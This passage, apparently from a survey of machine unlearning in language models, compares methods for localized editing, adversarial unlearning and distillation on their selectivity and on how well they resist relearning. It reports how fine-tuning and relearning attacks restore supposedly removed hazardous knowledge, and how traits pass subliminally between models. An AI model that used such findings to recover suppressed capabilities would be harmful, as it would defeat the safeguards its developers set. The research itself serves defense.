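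Both approaches need the forget set's effect to be separable from everything else. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) tries to bring this about in advance, with a K-FAC penalty during fine-tuning that discourages a task vector from affecting other tasks. Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026), in *Unmerge*, instead look for a separable part afterward. In each layer, they find the main directions of the activations for the forget and retain sets. They then subtract the part of the model's learned change that lies along the forget directions, shrinking it wherever the two sets overlap. If σ is the cosine of the angle between a forget direction and the retained ones, the share they subtract is, before an overall scaling,

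$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma+\lambda\sigma^2}$$

where λ sets the protection for retained knowledge and γ limits the size of the edit. With γ = 0 and λ = 4, they remove all of a direction that only the forget set uses and a fifth of one that both sets share fully.

Tang and colleagues tested this mainly on image classifiers, using a score that equals 1 when the edited model's accuracy matches the retrained model's. When they removed groups of five related classes from a pretrained network, the best version scored 0.985, compared with 0.858 for a plain task vector and 0.860 for NegMerge. Sign agreement added almost nothing to the plain task vector's score, which Tang and colleagues attribute to the overlap with retained directions. In a small TOFU test on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Unmerge reached a forget quality of only 0.13, though RMU with default settings did slightly worse, at 0.09.

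They also tried to remove half the images of each tree class. The edit reduced accuracy on both halves alike, because it removed what trees have in common rather than the influence of particular images. When the images were selected at random, the edit did almost nothing because they had no common content to subtract. These methods are therefore better suited to forgetting a subject than to deleting scattered records from many unrelated people.

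## Editing or pruning selected components

Gradient methods and task vectors can change weights all over a model. If the target knowledge occupies only a small part of the network, a developer could find and edit only that part. This should improve selectivity, because untouched weights keep whatever they store. It should also make forgetting last longer, because the edit would remove the knowledge instead of suppressing it.

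RMU already updates only three layers, but it doesn't look for the place where a model stores a given fact. Most attempts to find that place start with the MLPs. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) write an MLP's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$M=\sum_i m_i v_i$$

The activation m_i of neuron i depends on the text. The value vector v_i is fixed after training, and the neuron adds it to the output in proportion to m_i. One neuron might respond to mentions of Karachi and add a vector that makes "Pakistan" more likely. Removing that association would mean setting the neuron's activation to zero or changing its value vector.

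### Silencing neurons that leak phone numbers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, looked for such neurons in BERT-base, a small, older model that fills in blanks. They trained it on Enron emails and picked 20 phone numbers that it had memorized. To score a neuron, they raise its activation from zero to its usual value β in m = 20 steps and add up the gradients of the probability P of the private text:

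$$A=\frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\partial P}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=j\beta/m}$$

For a single token, A is roughly how much the neuron raises the token's probability. If the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.2 with the neuron off and 0.7 with it on, A is about 0.5. DEPN picks the neurons that rank highly for the largest number of private sentences and sets their activations to zero. Here it zeroed 200 neurons, about 0.5% of those in the model's MLPs.

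Wu and colleagues measured the leak as exposure, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the number of possible phone numbers to the true number's rank in the model's predictions. The table converts exposure into the true number's rank among about a million candidates.

| Model | Exposure | Equivalent rank | Perplexity on other emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the emails | 1.58 | 350,000 | 25.23 |
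| Trained on the emails | 15.74 | 19 | 3.07 |
| 200 selected neurons silenced | 9.78 | 1,200 | 3.11 |
| 200 random neurons silenced | 12.48 | 180 | 3.07 |
| Trained with differential privacy | 3.12 | 120,000 | 5.43 |

DEPN did little damage and took only 2.4% of the time needed for fine-tuning. But silencing random neurons achieved more than half of DEPN's reduction in exposure, with no measurable damage. The forgetting also depended on the wording of the prompt. For numbers that had followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 when the prompt used that phrase, but only from 13.41 to 12.96 when it used "My phone number is". When Wu and colleagues tried to remove 1,000 private items at once by silencing 2,000 neurons, exposure hardly changed (8.32 to 8.03) and perplexity rose to 3.81.

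According to *SIMU* (2025), most work on locating knowledge before unlearning used models like BERT, and few researchers had checked whether it transfers to models that generate text.

### Pruning neurons that are more active on unwanted text

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, applied pruning to text-generating models and tried to remove a whole skill, computer programming. They score each neuron by comparing its average absolute activation on the forget and retain sets:

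$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{mean}\,|z|\text{ on forget text}}{\text{mean}\,|z|\text{ on retain text}+\epsilon}$$

Here z is the neuron's activation and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method deletes the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculates the scores and repeats. Recalculating helps because other parts of a model sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

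A neuron's score is roughly its average activation on code divided by its average activation on other text. A neuron with averages of 0.6 and 0.2 scores about 3, but it is also active on other text, so deleting it removes some of what the model computes there. A neuron with averages of 0.06 and 0.01 scores about 6 and is deleted first, although it may contribute little to either kind of text.

In OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, removing about 80% of the accuracy on code also removed about 20% of the accuracy on general text. When the drop in general accuracy was limited to 5%, accuracy on code fell by about 35%. The side effects were large compared with RMU's on MMLU, but programming is a much broader target than hazardous biology. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from ordinary text.

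Pruning MLP neurons was often more selective than pruning neurons in the attention layers, which move information between tokens. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the accuracy lost on code and on general text was 59.6 points for MLP neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the difference between the models comes from dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. OPT's developers used it and Pythia's did not. If dropout is the cause, how well a developer can prune a skill depends partly on choices made before training. Pochinkov and Schoots did not test whether retraining would quickly restore the pruned skill because they considered it too expensive.

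### Choosing individual weights

Neurons are coarse units, since each one has thousands of weights. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, score each weight separately and use the retain set as well as the forget set. Suppose a developer multiplies a weight θ by 1 + μ, where μ is small. If g_f is the gradient of the forget loss for that weight, the forget loss changes by about μθg_f. But the model should also stay at the minimum of the retain loss, so the weights have to adjust, which adds a second term. Dividing by μ gives the score

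$$S=\theta g_f-\frac{1}{\gamma}\,g_r g_f$$

Here g_r is the gradient of the retain loss, and γ is a single number used in place of that loss's curvature. WAGLE, which can use any forget loss, ranks weights by the absolute value of S and trains only the highest-ranked ones.

For a weight of 0.5 with g_f = 2 and γ = 1, the score is 1 if g_r is 0, 0 if g_r is 0.5 and −5 if g_r is 3. The weight with g_r = 3 therefore ranks highest of the three, even though it matters most to the retained text. Cai and colleagues' scaling of task vectors would reduce the change to such a weight, so the two methods can differ on which weights are safe to edit.

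The table shows results for removing 20 TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives average forgetting followed by average utility, both between 0 and 1.

| Forget loss | All weights | Random weights | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.52 / 0.81 | 0.50 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.81 |
| NPO | 0.96 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.42 | 0.96 / 0.62 |
| Refusal training | 0.72 / 0.89 | 0.72 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.89 |

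WAGLE clearly helped NPO, which did the most damage without it, but its other gains were small. It made a larger difference in unlearning hazardous knowledge. With NPO on Zephyr-7B, adding WAGLE lowered final accuracy on WMDP biology from 33% to 30% and raised final MMLU accuracy from 38% to 50%, compared with 58% before unlearning. This experiment did not include a comparison with randomly selected weights, so some of the benefit may come from updating fewer weights.

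### Editing the layers that look up a fact

Causal tracing intervenes on the model's activations, whereas the scores above rely on gradients or activity. Researchers corrupt a prompt so that the model no longer produces the correct answer, then restore one component's activation to its value from the uncorrupted run. If the answer returns, that component has a causal role in producing it.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that choosing components by whether restoring them brings back the answer often identifies the wrong place to edit. When a model reads an athlete's name, early MLPs add information about the sport to the activations, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Restoring a later component can therefore bring the answer back even though the knowledge came from an earlier layer. Editing only the later component leaves the sport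 in the activations, so a differently worded question may still elicit it.

To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply in layers 2 to 7 of Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they edited the MLPs in those layers. Using classifiers this way works only if the answers fall into a few categories. For more varied facts, they first found the components that directly affect the answer, then the MLPs that supply those components with information.

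One experiment trained models to forget which athletes play basketball, applying the same loss to different parts of the network. The loss was −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct sport, so the penalty shrinks as that answer becomes less likely.

| Part updated | Original question | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
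| Parts found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 61.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

The first two columns of figures give accuracy on the forgotten athletes, so lower is better. Editing the lookup MLPs generalized best to multiple choice, while editing the components chosen by causal tracing did much worse than updating the whole model. Editing random components did not make the model forget even on the original question. Tuning could explain this failure, since Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for only three choices of components in their editing experiments and reused those rates for the others.

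They also tested relearning. After training the models to give wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes, they retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and asked about the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. However, their appendix describes edits to random parts, all MLPs and the whole model as competitive on this test, so the result is stronger evidence against causal tracing than for editing the lookup MLPs. With a more varied set of facts, retraining recovered no more than 7% after any of the edits, too little to rank them.

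### Sparse autoencoders

Even the right layer contains neurons that serve several concepts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts by rewriting an activation h as a sum of a few features:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i f_i v_i$$

Each v_i is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and most of the strengths f_i are zero for any one token. Researchers train the autoencoder to reproduce the model's activations from as few features as possible, and the features are often easier to interpret than neurons. The autoencoders in *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) have 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers and keep only 32 per token. Ideally, the activation for "adenovirus" would be roughly 3 times a virus feature plus 2 times a medicine feature, and a developer could remove the virus part without changing the medicine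 part.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) made an early attempt in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*. They picked features that were often active on the forget set and clamped them (fixed their strength at a chosen value) whenever they appeared. This is done while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) argues that this approach is weak because it ignores context, so it can disrupt harmless text on the same subject, as RMU does. The paper proposes dynamic guardrails, which also act at run time but intervene only when the wider context warrants it. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) also favors conditional clamping, and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) presents a more recent run-time method.

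Run-time methods suit a company that serves the model itself, but if it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the autoencoder and recover the suppressed knowledge. Two methods from 2025 therefore change the weights. *CRISP* (2025) selects features that are more active on the target text than on the retain set, then trains the model to stop activating them on the target text. PISCES, the method in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025), separates the MLP weights into features and edits the ones that encode the target concept. Its success depends on finding coherent features for that concept.

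*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) compared both methods with RMU on eight concepts, including baseball, gambling and uranium. The table gives accuracy on open-ended questions about the erased concepts.

| Model | PISCES | CRISP | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.5% | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.3% | 5.5% | 4.8% |

All three methods removed most of the answers, and none did best on both models. Using features did not consistently make forgetting stronger, so any argument for using them has to be based on selectivity or durability. Researchers also need a control to show that the choice of features matters. *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning* includes two, repeating its intervention on 64 selected features with 64 random features and with 64 random directions.

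### Does it matter where the edit happens?

Researchers often test whether they have located a fact in a model by editing the weights there and seeing whether the model's answer changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that a changed answer is weak evidence, because they could also change a fact by editing weights elsewhere. A successful edit doesn't establish that the location was necessary or that it was the best one to edit.

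Lee and colleagues examined the same question for unlearning. They used NPO to unlearn 20 TOFU authors from two recent models, updating only the 10% of value vectors that a localization method ranked highest. Updating randomly chosen value vectors gave a better overall trade-off between forgetting and retention than choosing them with WAGLE or two other methods. On OLMo2-7B, random selection scored 0.582 and WAGLE 0.517, but on Llama-3.1-8B the scores were much closer, at 0.529 and 0.525. WAGLE was designed for individual weights and had to be adapted, which may have weakened it.

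Poor localization could explain this result, so they ran a second experiment in which they knew which value vectors stored the knowledge. They trained a model on the retained authors, then taught it the other 20 by updating only a chosen 10% of its value vectors. They then unlearned those 20 authors by updating either the same value vectors or a different random 10%. They found no significant difference between the two choices with weighted gradient ascent, NPO, DPO or RMU. With NPO on Llama, the scores were 0.619 for the same vectors and 0.625 for the random ones.

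The sum at the start of this section illustrates a possible reason. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1 on a question about Hina Ameen. The first adds (0, 2), which encodes the fact, and the second adds (1, 0), for a total of (1, 2). Changing the first vector to (0, 0) removes the fact and leaves (1, 0). Changing the second to (1, −2) also leaves (1, 0), but the fact is still in the first vector, so a question that activates only the first neuron would bring it back. Two edits can therefore score equally well on forgetting and retention but differ in how long the forgetting lasts, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

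Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, did test this. They continued training OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, but restricted the updates for each group of people to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured localization precision, which is roughly the probability that an unlearning method changes a weight holding the forgotten details more than it changes a weight that doesn't hold them, so 0.5 is chance. On email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, and the two methods designed to locate knowledge did no better. An oracle that applied gradient difference only to the correct weights scored 0.915. It forgot slightly better than SimNPO and did less harm to general ability.

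They then fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each forgotten person. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but SimNPO leaked about as few phone numbers and driver's licenses as the oracle, despite changing mostly the wrong weights. The two methods also use different losses, so the oracle's advantage on email addresses may not come entirely from which weights it changed.

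*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion to Lee and colleagues. In a controlled experiment, it accurately identified where the knowledge had been placed, but those locations didn't predict which weights were better to edit. The best choice depended on the loss and the kind of personal data.

Boglioni and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the neurons selected for different memorized passages were largely the same. Even with perfect localization, deleting those neurons would damage many passages at once. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who must train on sensitive data confine it to chosen weights from the start. This would make removal much simpler, but it wouldn't help with models that are already trained.

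## Adversarial training and distillation for forgetting that lasts

Choosing which weights to edit has had mixed success in stopping forgotten knowledge from coming back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which further training recovered over 88% of what leading methods had supposedly removed. Some researchers respond by disturbing the model during unlearning so that the forgetting survives later changes. Others use a form of distillation, in which they give up some or all of the old weights and train a student model to reproduce only what the unlearned model still does.

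### Unlearning under disturbance

Ordinary unlearning lowers the forget loss of the model as it stands. Adversarial unlearning lowers it for the worst version of the model within reach of a small disturbance δ:

$$\min_\theta\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell_f(\theta,\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\Big]$$

The forget loss ℓ_f is low when the target is gone, so the inner maximization finds the disturbance, no larger than ε, that best restores the target. The outer minimization then changes the weights so that even this disturbance fails to restore it.

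Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, add the disturbance to the model's activations rather than to the prompt, which avoids a slow search through possible texts. When they trained models to resist jailbreaks, a method that searched for adversarial text needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as latent adversarial training (LAT). They also argue that activations represent ideas more abstractly than words do. If so, one disturbance to the activations may stand in for many differently worded prompts.

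Suppose a model has apparently forgotten that Hina Ameen comes from Karachi. A LAT step runs the model on a question about her and uses gradient descent to find a small vector that makes "Karachi" likely again when added to the activations. It then holds this vector fixed and updates the weights to lower the forget loss on the disturbed activations. It finds a new vector for each example. Sheshadri and colleagues generally disturb four evenly spaced layers, and only at the prompt tokens. They also mix in ordinary training on harmless text to keep the process stable.

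Suppose the model gives "Karachi" the probability σ(w·h + b), where σ turns a score into a probability, h = (1, 0) is the activation, w = (3, 4) and b = −6. The score is −3 and the probability is 0.05. The most damaging disturbance to h of length 1 is (0.6, 0.8), which points along w and raises the score to 2 and the probability to 0.88. Training could lower b to −11, which returns the disturbed score to −3, or shrink w to (0.3, 0.4) with b still at −6, which brings the disturbed score to −5.2. Shrinking w weakens the link between the activation and the answer, while lowering b suppresses the answer but leaves the link intact. Both changes reduce the loss, so LAT encourages removal but doesn't guarantee it. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise say that their results support, but don't confirm, the idea that LAT removes the parts of a model responsible for unwanted behavior.

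They tested LAT on Harry Potter with a variant of Eldan and Russinovich's method that also trains the model against the original text. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 0.575 before unlearning, 0.116 with the variant alone, and 0.039 with LAT added. Adding LAT also lowered MMLU accuracy from 45.6% to 43.9%. Eldan and Russinovich's own method scored 0.071 with an MMLU accuracy of 46.3%, so some of LAT's improvement only made up for a weakness in the variant.

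To unlearn hazardous knowledge, they added LAT to RMU and to a version of gradient ascent with the loss −log(1 − p). They then briefly retrained each unlearned Zephyr-7B model on text from the forget set.

| Model | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no unlearning | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Gradient ascent, then retraining | 63.0% | 42.2% |
| Gradient ascent with LAT, then retraining | 55.4% | 40.0% |
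| RMU, then retraining | 50.3% | 35.0% |
| RMU with LAT, then retraining | 43.0% | 31.0% |

Without LAT, retraining closed an average of 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models, compared with 59.9% with LAT. LAT therefore slowed relearning but was far from preventing it. The evidence that LAT improved RMU on biology is also weak, since the standard errors over three runs, 5.8 and 7.4 points, were about as large as the improvement. LAT lowered RMU's MMLU accuracy by a further 1.2 points. It was also hard to tune, because the results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation.

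### Flat regions in the space of weights

Retraining changes weights rather than activations, so disturbing the weights should be better preparation for it. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that researchers originally developed to help models generalize. Here δ is a change to the weights with a total length of at most ρ. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the most damaging small change is approximately

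$$\delta=\rho\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

and it raises the loss by about ρ times the length of g. With ρ = 0.01 and g = (3, 4), the change is (0.006, 0.008) and the loss rises by 0.05. Where the gradient is only (0.3, 0.4), the loss rises by 0.005. SAM therefore favors flat regions, where models with slightly different weights forget about equally well. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights by δ, computes the forget gradient there and applies it to the undisturbed weights, so it needs two forget gradients instead of one. A ρ of 0.001 gave little protection, and 0.1 interfered with the forgetting itself.

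Fan and colleagues used NPO, with and without SAM, to reduce Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP biology to 26%. Light retraining on forget text raised accuracy to 43% without SAM and 30% with it. Heavier retraining raised it to 63% and 55%, so most of the knowledge returned in both cases. SAM lowered MMLU accuracy from 44% to 42%, though NPO alone had already lowered it far more. Randomly perturbing the weights, or averaging weights from several points in training, also slowed relearning but generally gave less protection than SAM. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) has since adapted sharpness-aware unlearning to models that process both images and text.

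Knowledge can also return by accident when customers fine-tune a model for their own purposes, as they often do. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to make a model forget the MUSE news articles, which reduced its score for reproducing them from 58.4 to 2.5. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated commonsense puzzles about pronouns brought the score back to 57.3.

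Their method, invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), borrows from a technique for training models that work equally well in several environments. It treats a fine-tuning task as one such environment and adds a penalty to the unlearning objective ℓ_u:

$$\min_\theta\;\ell_u(\theta)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial\,\ell_{\text{task}}(w\cdot\theta)}{\partial w}\bigg|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

Here w·θ is the model with its outputs multiplied by w. For a single token, the derivative is the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the logit of the correct token. If these are 1.5 and 2, the derivative is −0.5 and the penalty is 0.25 before multiplying by λ. The penalty is zero when a small rescaling of the outputs wouldn't improve the model's performance on the task. Fine-tuning can change a model in many other ways, so the case for ILU depends on experimental results.

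The penalty used only grade-school math problems, but it also helped the forgetting last when Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on five other tasks. Averaged over the six tasks and three points during fine-tuning, the accuracy of RMU-unlearned Zephyr on WMDP biology was 58% without ILU and 35% with it. MMLU accuracy before fine-tuning was about the same with and without ILU, and the models learned the new tasks about equally well. With NPO, the improvement was smaller, from 53% to 44%. Basing the penalty on three tasks instead of one didn't help. Basing it on the forget set worked less well than using math, probably because the unlearning objective raises the loss on that text while the penalty can lower it again.

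To look for an explanation, Wang and colleagues compared the direction of the weight changes from unlearning with that of the changes from later fine-tuning. For a model unlearned with NPO, the two had a cosine similarity of −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the unlearning. With ILU, the cosine similarity was 0.09, so the two directions were nearly at right angles.

They also compared ILU with SAM by retraining Zephyr on forget text.

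| Method | Biology accuracy before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 48% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 44% | 46% |
| NPO with ILU | 44% | 50% |
| RMU | 32% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 40% |
| RMU with ILU | 32% | 46% |

SAM did better than ILU here, as one would expect, because it prepares the model for changes that directly oppose the forgetting. The size of its advantage is uncertain. After the same amount of retraining, NPO with SAM ended at 46% in this comparison but at 55% in the test by Fan and colleagues, where NPO started with much stronger forgetting and a greater loss of general ability.

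### The price of preparing for fine-tuning

Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) prepare for fine-tuning in the most direct way, by simulating it during unlearning and training the model so that the simulated fine-tuning fails. Wang and colleagues compared TAR with LAT and ILU on Llama-3-8B, using NPO's forget loss throughout. Before fine-tuning, all the unlearned models scored 27–28% on WMDP biology.

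| Method | Average biology accuracy during unrelated fine-tuning | MMLU before fine-tuning | Unlearning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71% | 62.4% | — |
| NPO | 39% | 56.8% | 15 minutes |
| LAT | 36% | 57.8% | 21 minutes |
| TAR | 30% | 58.6% | 5.2 days |
| ILU | 30% | 57.7% | 2 hours |

None of the three protective methods reduced general ability more than NPO alone did, so they differ mainly in computation. ILU matched TAR's protection in about one sixty-third of the time. LAT needed little computation but added little protection in this test.

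Each method also gave some protection against disturbances it hadn't trained for. LAT disturbs activations, but it also slowed relearning, which changes weights. Adversarial prompts substantially weakened the forgetting from plain NPO, but adding SAM, which disturbs weights, preserved it. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the first few tokens of a reply, where the model unlearned with plain NPO still behaved much like the original and the one trained with SAM did not.

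The min-max objective gives no guarantee against changes larger than its size limit, however. With SAM, the limit of 0.01 applies to the combined length of the changes to all the trained weights, and prolonged retraining can move a model much further than that. A method may also resist one kind of retraining and fail against another. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports this for RepNoise, which adds noise to the activations that harmful text produces. The paper also points out that TAR's developers found a few kinds of retraining that fully restored the removed knowledge.

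### Why a fresh student may not inherit what the teacher hides

Lee and colleagues attribute the problem to the old weights. In the earlier example of two neurons, the first still encoded a fact after unlearning, and the second canceled it. A student with random starting weights is trained only on outputs, which depend on the neurons' total. Nothing in this training rewards storing a fact in one neuron and canceling it in another, so the student will probably learn the total more directly. A copy of the unlearned model already produces the right total, so training it further on the same outputs doesn't push either neuron to change.

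They tested this with a teacher that had never been trained on Korean, the knowledge to be forgotten. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and another on English alone, which served as both the teacher and the retrained model. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's probabilities on both languages, until the outputs were almost identical. This would be nearly perfect unlearning by a measure that compares only outputs, such as TOFU's forget quality. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only one. A student that started from random weights and matched the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

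The same thing happened with arithmetic, where 300-million-parameter models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. Both students matched the same outputs and differed only in their starting weights, so this is unusually clear evidence that correct outputs alone do not make forgetting last.

A real developer has no such teacher and must use an unlearned model instead. Lee and colleagues tried gradient difference, RMU and maximum-entropy unlearning, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget text. In every case, a fresh student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and sometimes almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the target. The students trained on the same mixture as the original models, including the Korean text. The developer doesn't need to separate out the Korean text, because the student also learns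 the teacher's useless predictions about it. Only the unlearning step needs labeled examples, which made up less than 0.01% of the training data.

Distillation needs a good teacher, however. After maximum-entropy unlearning, the model scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%, and distillation improved its resistance less. *DUET* (2026) likewise found that a student trained on all the outputs of a model damaged by gradient ascent forgot poorly and lost much of its general knowledge.

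### UNDO: unlearn, add noise, then distill

Training a fresh student costs about as much as training the original model. Lee and colleagues therefore propose a compromise called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). They unlearn the target with an existing method, damage a copy of the resulting model, and train the damaged copy to reproduce the undamaged model's probabilities. The student's starting weights are

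$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where N is the kind of random noise normally used to initialize a network. The mixing coefficient α sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β sets the size of the noise. At α = 0 the student is an exact copy of the unlearned model, and at α = β = 1 it is a fresh network. For a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.2, α = 0.6 and β = 0.1 give 0.2 − 0.012 = 0.188.

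Most of the damage in this example comes from shrinking the weight rather than from the noise. This fits the experiments, in which α had a much larger effect than β on resistance to relearning and on the compute required. Noise helped mainly when α was as low as 0.1, and shrinking the weights without noise could also work.

Distillation stopped once the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on retained material, or after one pass through the training data. For Korean, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to computation, and an α of 0.2 already helped noticeably. Multiplication and division required an α of at least 0.55. At the strongest settings, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computation. After prolonged retraining, SAM and RepNoise had lost much of their effect, while UNDO with α = 0.6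 still resisted relearning well.

These savings are modest compared with those of ordinary unlearning, which takes minutes or hours. UNDO's main practical advantage over retraining is that it doesn't require labeling the whole training corpus. Lee and colleagues point out that developers already distill large models into smaller ones, and that unlearning the teacher first would add little computation. But their students were the same size as their teachers, so they didn't test this case directly.

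The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Using Gemma-2-2B with α = 0.25 and no noise, UNDO made both maximum-entropy unlearning and RMU more resistant to relearning on WMDP, but MMLU accuracy fell by about five points. Taking this loss into account, its trade-off between lasting forgetting and general ability was similar to that of other methods. A higher α did much more damage:

| α | MMLU after distillation |
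|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

At α = 0.6, the model does no better than guessing, so a low WMDP score would mean little. As *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues, a model that has lost its general abilities isn't robust in any meaningful sense. The paper also finds that moving far from the original weights is not enough, and that changes should target the weights that matter most to the forget set and avoid those that matter to the retain set. UNDO instead shrinks every weight by the same proportion and relies on distillation to repair the damage.

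Lee and colleagues attribute the losses to too little distillation. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount in Gemma's original training. Distilling the small models at α = 0.6 took about 35% of the original training amount for language and 20% for arithmetic. If the same shares applied to Gemma, distillation would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, over a thousand times as many as they used. A large developer could afford this, but these experiments don't show whether it would restore the lost abilities.

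Unlike adversarial training, distillation into a fresh student doesn't require anyone to guess how the model will later change. It can't prevent someone from teaching the model the subject again. At best, it makes this about as slow as teaching a model that never knew the subject.

### Traces in the teacher's outputs

Distillation could fail through subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from a teacher's outputs on unrelated subjects. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer general instructions. They removed anything related to counting letters or spelling, then trained a student from the same base model on the remaining answers. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

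A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, transferred only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student's predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's and 27% for a simple linear formula. When the student learned from the teacher's text alone, it picked up the answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation. UNDO also trains on probabilities, and its student starts as a damaged copy of the teacher, so its setup resembles the one in which the harder skill transferred.

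Researchers disagree about how much the shared starting point matters. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) finds that transfer requires the teacher and student to begin from the same initial weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found transfer without shared initial weights, but it was much weaker. They tested whether students picked up a teacher's preference for an animal from number sequences. Among students that showed a stronger preference than every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, compared with 0.8 when their initial weights and training data order differed.

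Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, report that subliminal learning disappears when all the student's weights are trained, but Tang and colleagues observed it in a smaller model trained that way. On balance, a fresh student is probably safer than a lightly damaged copy, which is another reason for a high α.

However, the teachers in these experiments displayed the skill or preference when asked, whereas an unlearned teacher doesn't. The same difference applies to *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025). Its students learned from a teacher's probabilities on part of a dataset and could then give some, and in some cases all, of the answers that the teacher had memorized for the rest. They did this by reconstructing how the teacher responds to any input, so a student that perfectly reconstructed an unlearned teacher would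 also fail to answer.

The relearning tests by Lee and colleagues are the most direct evidence, and they suggest that little suppressed knowledge passes to a fresh student. But Korean and multiplication are broad skills, and the models were very small. Individual facts in a large model might behave differently, especially if the teacher still outputs them in some contexts. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that in models that process images, the teacher tends to complete a forgotten answer when the student's reply already contains part of it, even if the prompt says the information is unknown. The method therefore removes the target tokens from the teacher's probabilities and rescales the rest before distillation. A developer can do this for a person's birthplace, but cannot list every token to remove for a subject like virology.

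## Prompts, filters and other methods that leave the weights alone

A company that offers its model only as a hosted service can control everything that enters and leaves the model, which is much cheaper than distilling a new student model. It can block a subject almost immediately, add others later, and lift a block if the request was a mistake. Because the weights don't change, answers about other subjects get worse only when the controls act on the wrong prompt. Customers who can prompt a model but can't train it can use only methods of this kind.

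Suppose Hina Ameen asks the company to make its model forget her, and a user then asks which genre she writes in. The original model would answer "geology".

### Telling the model not to answer

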